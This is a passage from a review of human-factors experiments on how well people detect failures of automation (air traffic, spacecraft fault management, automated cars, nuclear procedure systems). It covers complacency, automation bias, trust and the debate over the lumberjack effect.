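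If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people. The difference of 0.42 then corresponds to about 20 people, 0.15 to about seven, and 0.08 to about four. The finding about highlighting alone is therefore much better supported than the small reduction in misses when highlighting kept working, although the gain of 23.6 seconds is consistent with that reduction.

When everything failed, the miss rate was 27 percentage points lower for people with both kinds of automation than for people with highlighting alone. This is odd, because neither group had any help with the critical conflict. One possible reason is that automatic resolution had been dealing with the highlighted pairs, which left people time to look at the others. Participants with highlighting alone had to judge each highlighted pair and act on it, so they may have had little attention left for unmarked aircraft. If so, implementation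 automation helped people catch a failure by reducing their workload.

The results of the two air traffic experiments seem inconsistent, since people with highlighting responded faster in one and missed far more failures in the other. The number of failures may explain this. Griffiths and colleagues averaged response times across six failures, so students could learn early that some conflicts went unmarked and start searching for them. Participants in the second experiment had no such warning. The 12.1-second difference also excludes every conflict that a student failed to resolve, so a group that missed many conflicts could still appear faster if it resolved the rest quickly.

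Neither the first experiment nor the second settles whether implemented actions are harder to check than recommended ones. In both, the lower degree of automation made no recommendations, and the automation failed only by leaving something out. A recommendation to send one aircraft to 38,000 feet would have given the controller a specific action to judge. If the automation had ordered an aircraft into another's path, the new altitude would have appeared beside the aircraft and in the event log. The controller might have caught the error more easily because the altitude was visible, or less easily because the software seemed to have already dealt with the pair. Of these experiments, only the one with the submarine task had automation that completed a wrong action without requiring approval.

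### Fault management with a chance to object

Two older sets of experiments included automation that recommended actions, in a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system sometimes developed faults. The results don't show a simple decline in checking as automation does more.

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) gave operators an expert system at one of three levels of automation. At the low level, the system was a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10 per cent of trials, the support failed completely and the operators had to find the fault themselves.

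The time needed to identify a fault increased more at the medium level than at the high level, although Lorenz and colleagues had expected the high level to leave operators worst prepared for automation failure. The operators' information sampling suggested that this was because those at the high level, who did not have to carry out recoveries while the automation worked, used the time to assess the faults. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that automation that implements actions can improve people's understanding of faults if the interface makes information easy to sample.

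This result is the opposite of what the out-of-the-loop account predicts, but it concerns recovery after support disappears. Operators have little trouble noticing that something is wrong when their expert system stops giving any diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't contradict the submarine experiment, in which people had to discover that automation that seemed to be working was not.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, pointed out two problems with the comparison. Practice effects were strong, and the levels differed in time pressure. At the high level, operators had a fixed interval in which to veto a recovery, so checking the system during that interval did not delay the recovery, whereas every check delays an operator who has to carry out the recovery manually. Operators at the high level may have checked more because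 of the fixed interval as much as because they had no manual work to do.

Manzey and colleagues used essentially the same task but replaced the timer with a confirmation step. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose and manage faults in the supply of oxygen and nitrogen to a space capsule, then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. Each of the other three had a different aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis, the second also recommended what to do, and the third carried out all the actions itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours of work before it gave a wrong one.

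The wrong diagnosis was followed by 42.9 per cent of students who received only a diagnosis, 50 per cent of those who received recommendations and 35.7 per cent of those whose aid implemented actions. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The aids clearly misled students, but error rates did not differ significantly among the three types of aid, and students with the implementing aid made the fewest errors.

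Of the 14 students in each group, seven made errors with recommendation and five with implementation. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 50 percentage points fewer errors with implementation to about 20 points more. The experiment therefore could not rule out a sizeable disadvantage for implementation, though the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

A more basic reason for the difference from the submarine result is that the implementing aid did nothing until the student confirmed its diagnosis. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, all three groups had to decide whether to accept it. Even the most highly automated aid was still making a recommendation at that point, because no repair went ahead if the student did nothing. The submarine automation entered its wrong classifications without waiting for confirmation. The two experiments are consistent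 with the view that detection suffers most when the automation no longer requires a decision from the person, and that automating the steps after that decision does less harm. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

### Quicker acceptance and incomplete checks

The aid that implemented actions did not produce more errors, but it changed how students checked its diagnoses. Students using it took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28.3 seconds for students who received only a diagnosis and 28.5 seconds for those who also received recommendations. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so students using the implementing aid must have accepted them sooner.

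Much of this reduction in checking was harmless. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on individual readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. In all three groups, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regarded this as efficient checking rather than complacency, because the students had learned which readings they needed.

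In the most complex cases, two different faults could produce the same readings, and students had to intervene in the system to tell them apart. Those with the implementing aid completed fewer of the necessary steps than the others. They usually opened the readings but omitted the interventions. Manzey and colleagues noted that these students never had to carry out control actions after confirming a repair, and suggested that the habit of not acting had carried over to their checking.

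The implementing aid also affected manual performance after the researchers took the aids away. Students who had kept managing the faults themselves were better at keeping oxygen within its limits than at the start, while those who had used the implementing aid were slightly worse. The students who had used the implementing aid had not fallen behind in diagnosing faults, which they had kept practising by checking the aid, so the loss was specific to the work the aid had taken over. The effect was weak, but a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens to skills over months or years.

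### Checking without taking anything in

Eighteen students in the three aided groups followed the wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened every reading they needed, which is consistent with complacency. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed and still accepted the diagnosis, even though the readings plainly contradicted it.

When the diagnosis was wrong, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on correct diagnoses, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. The two groups had behaved alike until then. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had kept up the routine of checking without paying attention to what they saw.

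A second experiment tested this with 88 engineering students, all of whom used the implementing aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the simulation stopped and the student had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings showed.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything they needed to. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these reported that nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four had similar trouble recalling the readings.

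Asking people afterwards can't fully establish whether they failed to take in a reading or the diagnosis later distorted their memory of it, and four students are very few. But the pattern matches the behaviour in the first experiment, and it means a log showing that an operator opened the right screens is poor evidence that they checked the action. It also complicates the explanation that implemented actions delay detection mainly by removing the reason to look, because prompting these students to look would not have helped them.

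The second experiment also gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44 students, 2 (4.5 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before (20.4 per cent). When the aid was right, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the essential readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the rest. The early-failure group's trust slowly recovered as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before.

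Sethumadhavan found that people with higher levels of automation remained slower after a first failure. This need not conflict with the result from Manzey and colleagues, who gave everyone the same aid and compared people who had seen a failure with people who had not. One failure might make everyone more careful and still leave a gap between people with different kinds of automation.

A longer run of successes did not make errors more common. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. This difference was not significant, but it goes against the idea that each success makes people less careful. Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours may be too few to make people careless, especially when the instructions have just warned them to expect mistakes.

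The studies below differ as much in how the automation failed as in how much it did.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Classifying and tracking contacts from a submarine | No automation, recommendation, implementation | Wrong classifications, recommended or entered | Implementation group less likely to detect the failure than recommendation group; no loss of situation awareness or return-to-manual performance against no automation |
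| Sethumadhavan | Simulated air traffic | Information acquisition, information analysis, action selection, implementation | Unreliable collision detection | Slower detection at higher levels than with information acquisition |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Simulated air traffic | Highlighting, automatic resolution | Six conflicts not highlighted or not resolved | 12.1 seconds slower with automatic resolution; no reliable difference in accuracy |
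| Air traffic experiment with 192 participants | Simulated air traffic | Highlighting, automatic resolution, both | One conflict not highlighted, not resolved or neither | Working highlighting sped detection by 23.6 seconds; miss rate 0.42 higher when highlighting alone failed than when resolution alone failed |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Faults in spacecraft life support | Fault-finding guide, recommendation, implementation with approval or veto | Complete loss of support | Fault identification slowed more with recommendation than with implementation |
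| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Faults in spacecraft life support | No aid, diagnosis, recommendation, implementation after confirmation | One wrong diagnosis | 42.9%, 50% and 35.7% of aided groups followed it, no significant difference; less checking of complex faults with implementation |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Faults in spacecraft life support | Earlier failure or none, all with implementation after confirmation | Wrong diagnosis at the end of the session | 4.5% followed it after an earlier failure, 20.4% without one |

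## Experiments on complacency, trust and rare failures

Among students who used the same aid, heard the same warnings and faced the same wrong diagnosis, some caught the error and others accepted it. The level of automation can't explain this difference. Several experiments have kept the automation's role constant and varied other conditions, such as people's other tasks, how long they had already been watching and what they expected.

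### Other work and steady automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between the low and high shares every ten minutes for the others.

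After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. This is probably not only because people monitor good automation less closely, since the constant conditions included a routine that failed often. Constant reliability, even if mediocre, may let people settle into one way of dividing their attention, whereas reliability that changes every ten minutes keeps giving them a reason to check the routine again.

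The disadvantage vanished when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Their opinion of the automation was not enough by itself to make them miss failures. They missed them when they also had to track the target and manage the fuel, as one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model.

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) studied how people divide their attention among several automated displays. Their 96 participants monitored three displays, which were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, once under low workload and once under high workload. Participants detected failures less well under high workload, but about equally well at every level of reliability. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention roughly equally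 across the three displays throughout the experiment.

An ideal monitor would have looked most often at the least reliable display. If the best rate of looking is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, as in the earlier formula, and a failure on any display does equal harm, then displays that fail 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the time should get about 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the looks. Someone who looks at all three equally often checks the most reliable display too much and the least reliable one too little.

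Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust a set of displays as one system. But the participants may simply have scanned the screen in a regular pattern, whatever they thought of each display. Either explanation would account for why they checked displays with a good record as much as the others.

### One failure, early or late

In these experiments the automation failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman tested the harder case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

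People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than people who monitored the engines for malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Detection also declined in the simple vigilance task, but people who only monitored the engines detected the failure equally well early and late.

When a failure comes late rather than early, the person has been watching for longer and the automation has been right for longer. Both were true for the group that only monitored the engines, yet its performance did not decline. So half an hour of watching automation work correctly is not enough to cause misses in every task. The group with three tasks may have paid less attention to the engine display as the other work went on, while the simple vigilance task may have been too dull to hold anyone's attention.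 If so, performance fell for different reasons in the two groups, and reducing the workload would help only the group with three tasks.

Detection also declined over time in a Rice University and Texas Tech University study of 60 drivers in a simulated, partially automated car. The longer the drivers had been in the car, the less able they were to detect hazards that the automation had missed, according to Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019).

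Long sessions tend to include long gaps between events, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied them separately. Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes judging whether an autopilot's changes to speed, heading, altitude and flaps followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. Short gaps were much more common than long ones, so volunteers could not infer from a long wait that a change was due.

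Volunteers responded more slowly after longer gaps. They also looked around the display less after long gaps and later in the session. Other measures, including blinks and how wide the eyes were open, distinguished disengagement from drowsiness. This suggests that someone can disengage from a quiet display without being drowsy.

The study had 12 volunteers, so its estimates are rough. They judged a visible change, which is easier than finding a failure nobody has pointed to. The analysis also left out the roughly 10 per cent of trials in which a volunteer gave no answer. If some of those were lapses, the response times understate the effect of waiting.

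Manzey and colleagues found no rise in errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses. However, their students had to accept or reject every diagnosis, so they kept making decisions throughout the run. A long run of correct automation may be more harmful when it leaves the supervisor with nothing to do.

### Expecting a failure without having seen one

A supervisor may have good reason to expect automation to fail even if it never has. For instance, a controller might know that a conflict detector struggles in bad weather before seeing it miss a conflict. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) tested whether such knowledge helps in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*.

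The participants controlled simulated air traffic with or without automation that detected and resolved conflicts. The automation missed one conflict. The instructions described its reliability as constant or variable, and determined whether participants expected high or low reliability when the failure occurred. The automation behaved the same way before the failure regardless of the instructions, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about it.

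Participants detected the failure better when it happened at a time when they expected the automation to have low reliability. Because the experimenters controlled this expectation, the result is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation with trust ratings. Participants also trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and their trust rose with time on the task before the failure.

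Participants who expected trouble may have detected failures better because they looked more often, or because they needed less evidence before they intervened. Under the formula for the best criterion, someone who goes from expecting one failure in 100 to expecting one in five should need only about a twenty-fifth as much evidence, even if they look no more often. If participants did need less evidence, they should also have made more needless interventions.

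Bowden and colleagues also found that participants with automation reported less workload and felt more disengaged, but did no better on the tasks that were not automated. This fits poorly with the idea that people miss failures because they use the time automation saves to do other tasks better, and suggests that participants may have left some of that time unused.

Experiencing a failure also changes what people expect. The students tested by Manzey and colleagues were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already encountered one. A first failure is therefore especially easy to miss, but experiencing one doesn't stop everyone from missing later failures in the same session. People in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures even though the automation kept producing them.

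### Missing prompts and wrong prompts

Automation can mislead people by failing to alert them to a problem or by giving them a wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment that measured both effects in 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

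Half of the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Both groups saw identical gauges and maps and got no prompt on these events, so the difference came from having an aid the rest of the time. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so some misses may just have been slow responses.

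The aid's wrong directives led to even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although they could have seen from the gauges or the map that each one was wrong. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. The aid's failures were not rare, since it made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the poor performance of students with aids as a warning about cockpit design. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, because it helped with the many events it announced correctly. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much worse it is to mishandle one of its failures than a routine event.

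Students with the aid tracked no better than the others and found the experiment just as difficult. So, as in Bowden's experiment, there is no sign that they overlooked gauges because they were getting more done on other tasks.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied the first failure after repeated correct performance and separated the two kinds of error by cause. They attributed errors from incorrect advice to automation bias, and failures to cope with missing advice to complacency. Incorrect advice might be worse because missing advice harms people who have stopped looking for themselves, while incorrect advice can also harm people who are still looking, by giving them an answer before they have formed their own.

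In Skitka's experiment, students followed 65 per cent of wrong directives and missed 41 per cent of events that the automation did not announce. Foroughi and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern, in which participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times more often than its false alarms.

The two results are compatible if detection depends on what the automation prompts people to do. A false alarm draws attention to a particular place, where the person can see that nothing is wrong. Skitka's aid also named the button to press, and pressing it took less effort than checking. A wrong message may therefore be easier to catch when it prompts people to inspect something than when it prompts them to act. None of these experiments varied only the type of prompt, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

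### A car that drifts without warning

When an automated car steers wrongly, the driver's view of the road changes, whereas a wrong label on a display stays where it is. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly people catch such a steering error when no alarm sounds. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised an automated car in a simulator as it went round a bend at about 18 miles per hour. In every 15-second trial, the car began to turn too much or too little, as a real car might if it followed the wrong road marking. Drivers took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

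The main measure was time to lane crossing, the number of seconds before the car would reach the edge of the road if nobody acted. It indicates how urgent a failure is at its start and how much safety margin the driver has left at takeover.

On average, the margin at takeover was 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 times the time available at the start. The table shows the margins this formula gives for the four failures that every driver experienced repeatedly.

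| Time available when the failure began | Average response time | Average margin at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 9.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Drivers took five times as long to respond to the gentlest of these failures as to the sharpest, but had more than three times as much margin left when they responded. Mole and colleagues suggested that drivers might add up the visible error over time, so that a small error has to persist for longer before it prompts a response. If so, an attentive driver can respond slowly because the evidence is weak, and a long detection time does not prove complacency, even when the failure is silent.

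In half of the trials, drivers also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button for each target letter and kept count. This added mental load cut the average margin at takeover by about a tenth of a second and made responses roughly 10 per cent more variable. At the same margin, drivers turned the wheel about 12 per cent less in their first correction with the added load than without it.

Cars leave the road because of the slowest responses, so a listening task that delays the average response by only a tenth of a second can still matter. Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate new drivers, and counted the car as leaving the road if the driver took over with less than half a second to spare. When the automation failure left 2 seconds to respond, the predicted rate of leaving the road was 1.3 per cent without the listening task and 4.4 per cent with it. When more than 4 seconds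 were available, the rates were about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. The task therefore roughly tripled the predicted risk in both cases.

About 61 per cent of the variation in margins came from differences between responses by the same driver, and about 35 per cent from differences between drivers. Choosing only the drivers with the best averages would still leave much of the risk, because a driver who usually responds in good time will sometimes respond late.

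In the simulator itself, the car left the road in only nine trials. Mole and colleagues regarded their predictions as a best case, because drivers met failures again and again, had no traffic to deal with and had few reasons to look away. (The simulator did not move, however, and drivers in a real car might feel the drift sooner.)

Earlier research had found that drivers who met an unexpected request to take over were about a second slower than drivers who had met one before. With a further second of delay added to reflect the possible effect of surprise, the model predicted that a car that stopped turning on a typical bend on a rural road or motorway would leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of cases.

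That figure is more a warning than a forecast, because the extra second comes from drivers who were asked to take over, rather than drivers who had to discover a failure. The rural bend also gives a driver only 1.6 seconds, less than any failure in the experiment, and at 60 miles per hour instead of 18. Still, the calculation shows how little spare time a surprised driver has. In the sharpest failure tested, the average driver took over with about 1.1 seconds left.

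### Whether overtrust is the cause

The usual explanation for missed failures is that people trust automation too much. Some of the best evidence comes from Bowden and colleagues, who found that participants who expected high reliability trusted the automation more and detected its failure less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), a paper on a questionnaire that measures people's tendency towards complacency, cites research in which people who reported more trust monitored less effectively.

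But neither finding shows overtrust, which means trust beyond what the automation's reliability warrants. Bowden's participants believed the instructions about when reliability would be high, so it was reasonable for them to trust the automation more at those times. Even reasonable trust can lead someone to miss a rare failure.

Skitka's results fit the explanation even less well. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but students who used it put the figure at about 81 per cent, so they thought it missed events three times as often as it did. Judging by these estimates, they trusted the aid less than it deserved, yet they still missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce.

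Other answers on Skitka's questionnaire did predict errors. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.59 for wrong directives followed. So did students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. People may leave a job to an aid they consider fallible if they feel the job is no longer theirs.

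The evidence on perceived reliability is less clear. Skitka's table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but she describes the opposite relationship in the text. Even if the table is correct, doubt may have led students to check the aid, or checking may have exposed more of its mistakes and given them reason to doubt it. Students answered the questions only after the last flight, so we can't tell from their answers which came first.

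Trust is an attitude that doesn't always determine whether people check automation. Slides published by the National Academies, citing work by Pharmer, Wickens, Clegg and Smith (2021), say that the correlation between trust and dependence on automation is positive but often low. Someone may follow an aid they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check an aid they trust completely because the rules require it.

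*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often measured complacency by whether people miss a failure or respond to it too slowly. In an experiment that uses only this measure, complacency can't explain the misses or delays, because it is just another name for them.

Higher trust ratings have also been linked to both worse and better performance. Griffiths and colleagues found that rising trust preceded slower responses in one air traffic experiment and accompanied more resolved conflicts in another. This is most likely because people can give the same rating for different reasons. Someone who gives a higher rating because nothing seems to have gone wrong lately has begun to check less, and will be slower to find a failure. Someone who gives it because they have learned what the automation handles well will focus their checks on the cases it doesn't, and find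 more failures.

Experience of failures can also create a correlation between trust and detection, even if trust doesn't affect detection. A person who catches an early failure trusts the automation less and watches for the next one, while a person who misses it has no reason to do either. Low trust then goes with good detection because catching the failure produced both. Light traffic could instead make high trust go with good detection, since it may make the automation seem capable and also give the person enough time to find what the automation has missed.

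Slower and more accurate responses may come from the same behaviour, because average response time includes only resolved conflicts. If people resolve more of the difficult conflicts when their trust is high, those late resolutions will raise the average, and trust will seem to slow them down.

To test whether overtrust makes people miss automation failures, an experiment would have to raise their trust without telling them anything new about when the automation fails, and record where they look before a failure. If they checked the automation less often and then missed more failures, trust would be a cause. Existing experiments provide stronger evidence that competing work and expectations about when a failure is likely cause people to miss failures, because experimenters have varied both directly.

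## Pooled results and tests with professional operators

Individual experiments on the degree of automation are often too small to be conclusive, and their results conflict. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey statistically combined the results of 18 of these experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They concluded that the more automation does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Most of the people in those experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same pattern among nuclear power plant operators and did not find it, and researchers still disagree about why.

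### How the meta-analysis worked

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. They include Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, Sethumadhavan's air traffic experiment and the first spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

Onnasch and colleagues only ranked the conditions within each experiment, because nobody knows whether the step from highlighting a conflict to recommending a solution is larger or smaller than the step from recommending it to carrying it out. They gave manual work rank 0 and ranked one system above another if it did more at some stage, or took on later stages, without doing less elsewhere.

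They ranked the results as well. Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise they tied. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. In the version that allows for ties, it is

τ = (*A* − *D*) / √(*P*₁*P*₂)

where *A* is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied in each ranking. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which tie. Then τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

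This method does not measure the size of an effect. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute give the same τ if both are statistically significant, and an experiment too small to detect a real effect contributes a zero. Onnasch and colleagues used it because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

The table gives the average correlation of each outcome with the degree of automation.

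| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but also reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens named it after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

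The evidence is strongest for routine performance. Of the nine experiments that included an automation breakdown, five showed worse performance with more automation, three showed almost no relationship and one showed better performance. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five showed a loss with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The workload result is weaker than Onnasch and colleagues reported. They gave a *p* value of about .05, but their test statistic (*t* = −1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided *p* of about .11.

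### Breakdowns are not undetected errors

The failure result covers experiments in which the automation failed completely and people had to take over the task. It therefore measures return-to-manual performance, and the meta-analysis has no pooled miss rate or detection time.

Onnasch and colleagues counted missed failures as indirect evidence of lost situation awareness, whether participants followed wrong advice without noticing the error or failed to act because no alert came. The pooled loss of awareness therefore partly reflects missed failures, so it isn't independent evidence that people miss failures because they have lost awareness.

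Onnasch and colleagues separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that selects or carries out actions. The average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They proposed a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting actions, because they thought choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation. They advised keeping people partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery matters.

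Little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. In one of them, the spacecraft experiment, the loss of manual skill was weak. The boundary is plausible, but two experiments from the same group can't establish it.

Even strong evidence for a boundary at that point would not show that implemented actions are harder to check than recommended ones, because both are on the same side of it.

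### Air traffic controllers and a failed conflict aid

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone but students. Two of the four tested military personnel, who had no expertise in the task in one experiment and only partly relevant expertise in the other, which used a futuristic task. The other two tested airline pilots and air traffic controllers.

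Only Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) experiment with controllers measured performance after the automation failed. Twenty experienced controllers worked with and without an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the aid when it worked (*p* = .01). When it failed, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically reliable (*p* = .14). The controllers always used the unreliable aid last, so practice may have improved their performance and hidden part of the failure's effect.

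In the meta-analysis, this experiment scores zero on every outcome, including routine performance. When an experiment had several measures, Onnasch and colleagues merged them into one ranking, which may be why the benefit of the working aid disappeared. Performance after failure also scores zero, although it differed in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts. That difference shouldn't count as confirmation of the effect, but the experiment is also poor evidence that professionals are immune to it.

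Metzger and Parasuraman's aid pointed out conflicts and left the controllers to resolve them, so the experiment didn't test whether controllers are slower to notice a wrong instruction when the software has already sent it to an aircraft.

### Procedure automation in a nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professionals doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the workings of a whole plant. Eight crews of three operators used a computerised procedure system, software that guides a crew through the steps of an operating procedure. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, from manual execution upwards, with a different variant of the scenario at each degree.

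Every scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. Sixteen pilot valves had to open and close, but one failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A new disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, then required the same relief system to operate, as did an automatic reactor shutdown later. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

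In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report results from what appears to be the same experiment, which Norwegian researchers at the Halden Reactor Project ran in 2002. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted. This effect was large and accounted for about 30 per cent of the relevant variation in scores.

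The operators themselves were less positive, reporting worse cooperation with the machine and more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Both effects were statistically clear. Judging from the reported tests, the ratings came from about 22 individual operators, whereas performance was measured per crew, with only eight values per condition. The ratings may therefore have shown an effect partly because there were more of them.

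Two related studies also did not find the expected drawbacks. In an experiment in a French simulator, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, awareness or how well participants performed during failures. However, most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers looked for episodes in which operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but after expert review they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. They did not vary the degree of automation, so they could not compare these results with performance under less automation.

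### Whether the experiment tested the right failure

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that a valve had failed, not the procedure system. They argued that a proper test would have made the procedure system become unavailable, recommend a wrong step or leave out critical information. Software that helps crews manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve as long as the software itself keeps working.

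In 2024, Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point because many real automation failures begin in the equipment around the automation. She is right by the functional definition of an automation failure, since the procedure could not continue and the crew lost the support it was meant to provide. But an automated procedure that stops is much easier to notice than one that carries on after a wrong step. The experiment therefore tested recovery and fault management more than the detection of silent failures.

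Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning had classified the results inconsistently. Their 2018 table of professional studies lists the null result under routine performance and leaves the column for failure performance empty, but in the 2020 paper the same kind of result counts as failure performance.

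### What the operators knew

The measure of situation awareness drew more sustained criticism. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had not understood when the valve failed.

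In their 2024 rejoinder, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve was a problem throughout the scenario, so experienced operators would have kept it in mind. They had also chosen importance ratings to avoid interrupting the work, since the usual method stops the simulation and blanks the displays to ask questions. An earlier method at Halden had tracked whether operators looked at the important displays, and its scores correlated with those from the usual method. The ratings were meant to capture the same focus with less effort.

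That background makes the measure reasonable but doesn't validate it, because the correlation was between two other measures. Knowing which parameters matter is useful, and more automated procedures may have given crews time to work that out. But this knowledge is different from knowing the plant's state when something goes wrong, which is what an operator needs to catch a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied, fairly, that their critics rejected importance ratings as a measure of awareness, even though the meta-analysis had used a measure based on whether people followed wrong advice.

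### What a null result from eight crews can show

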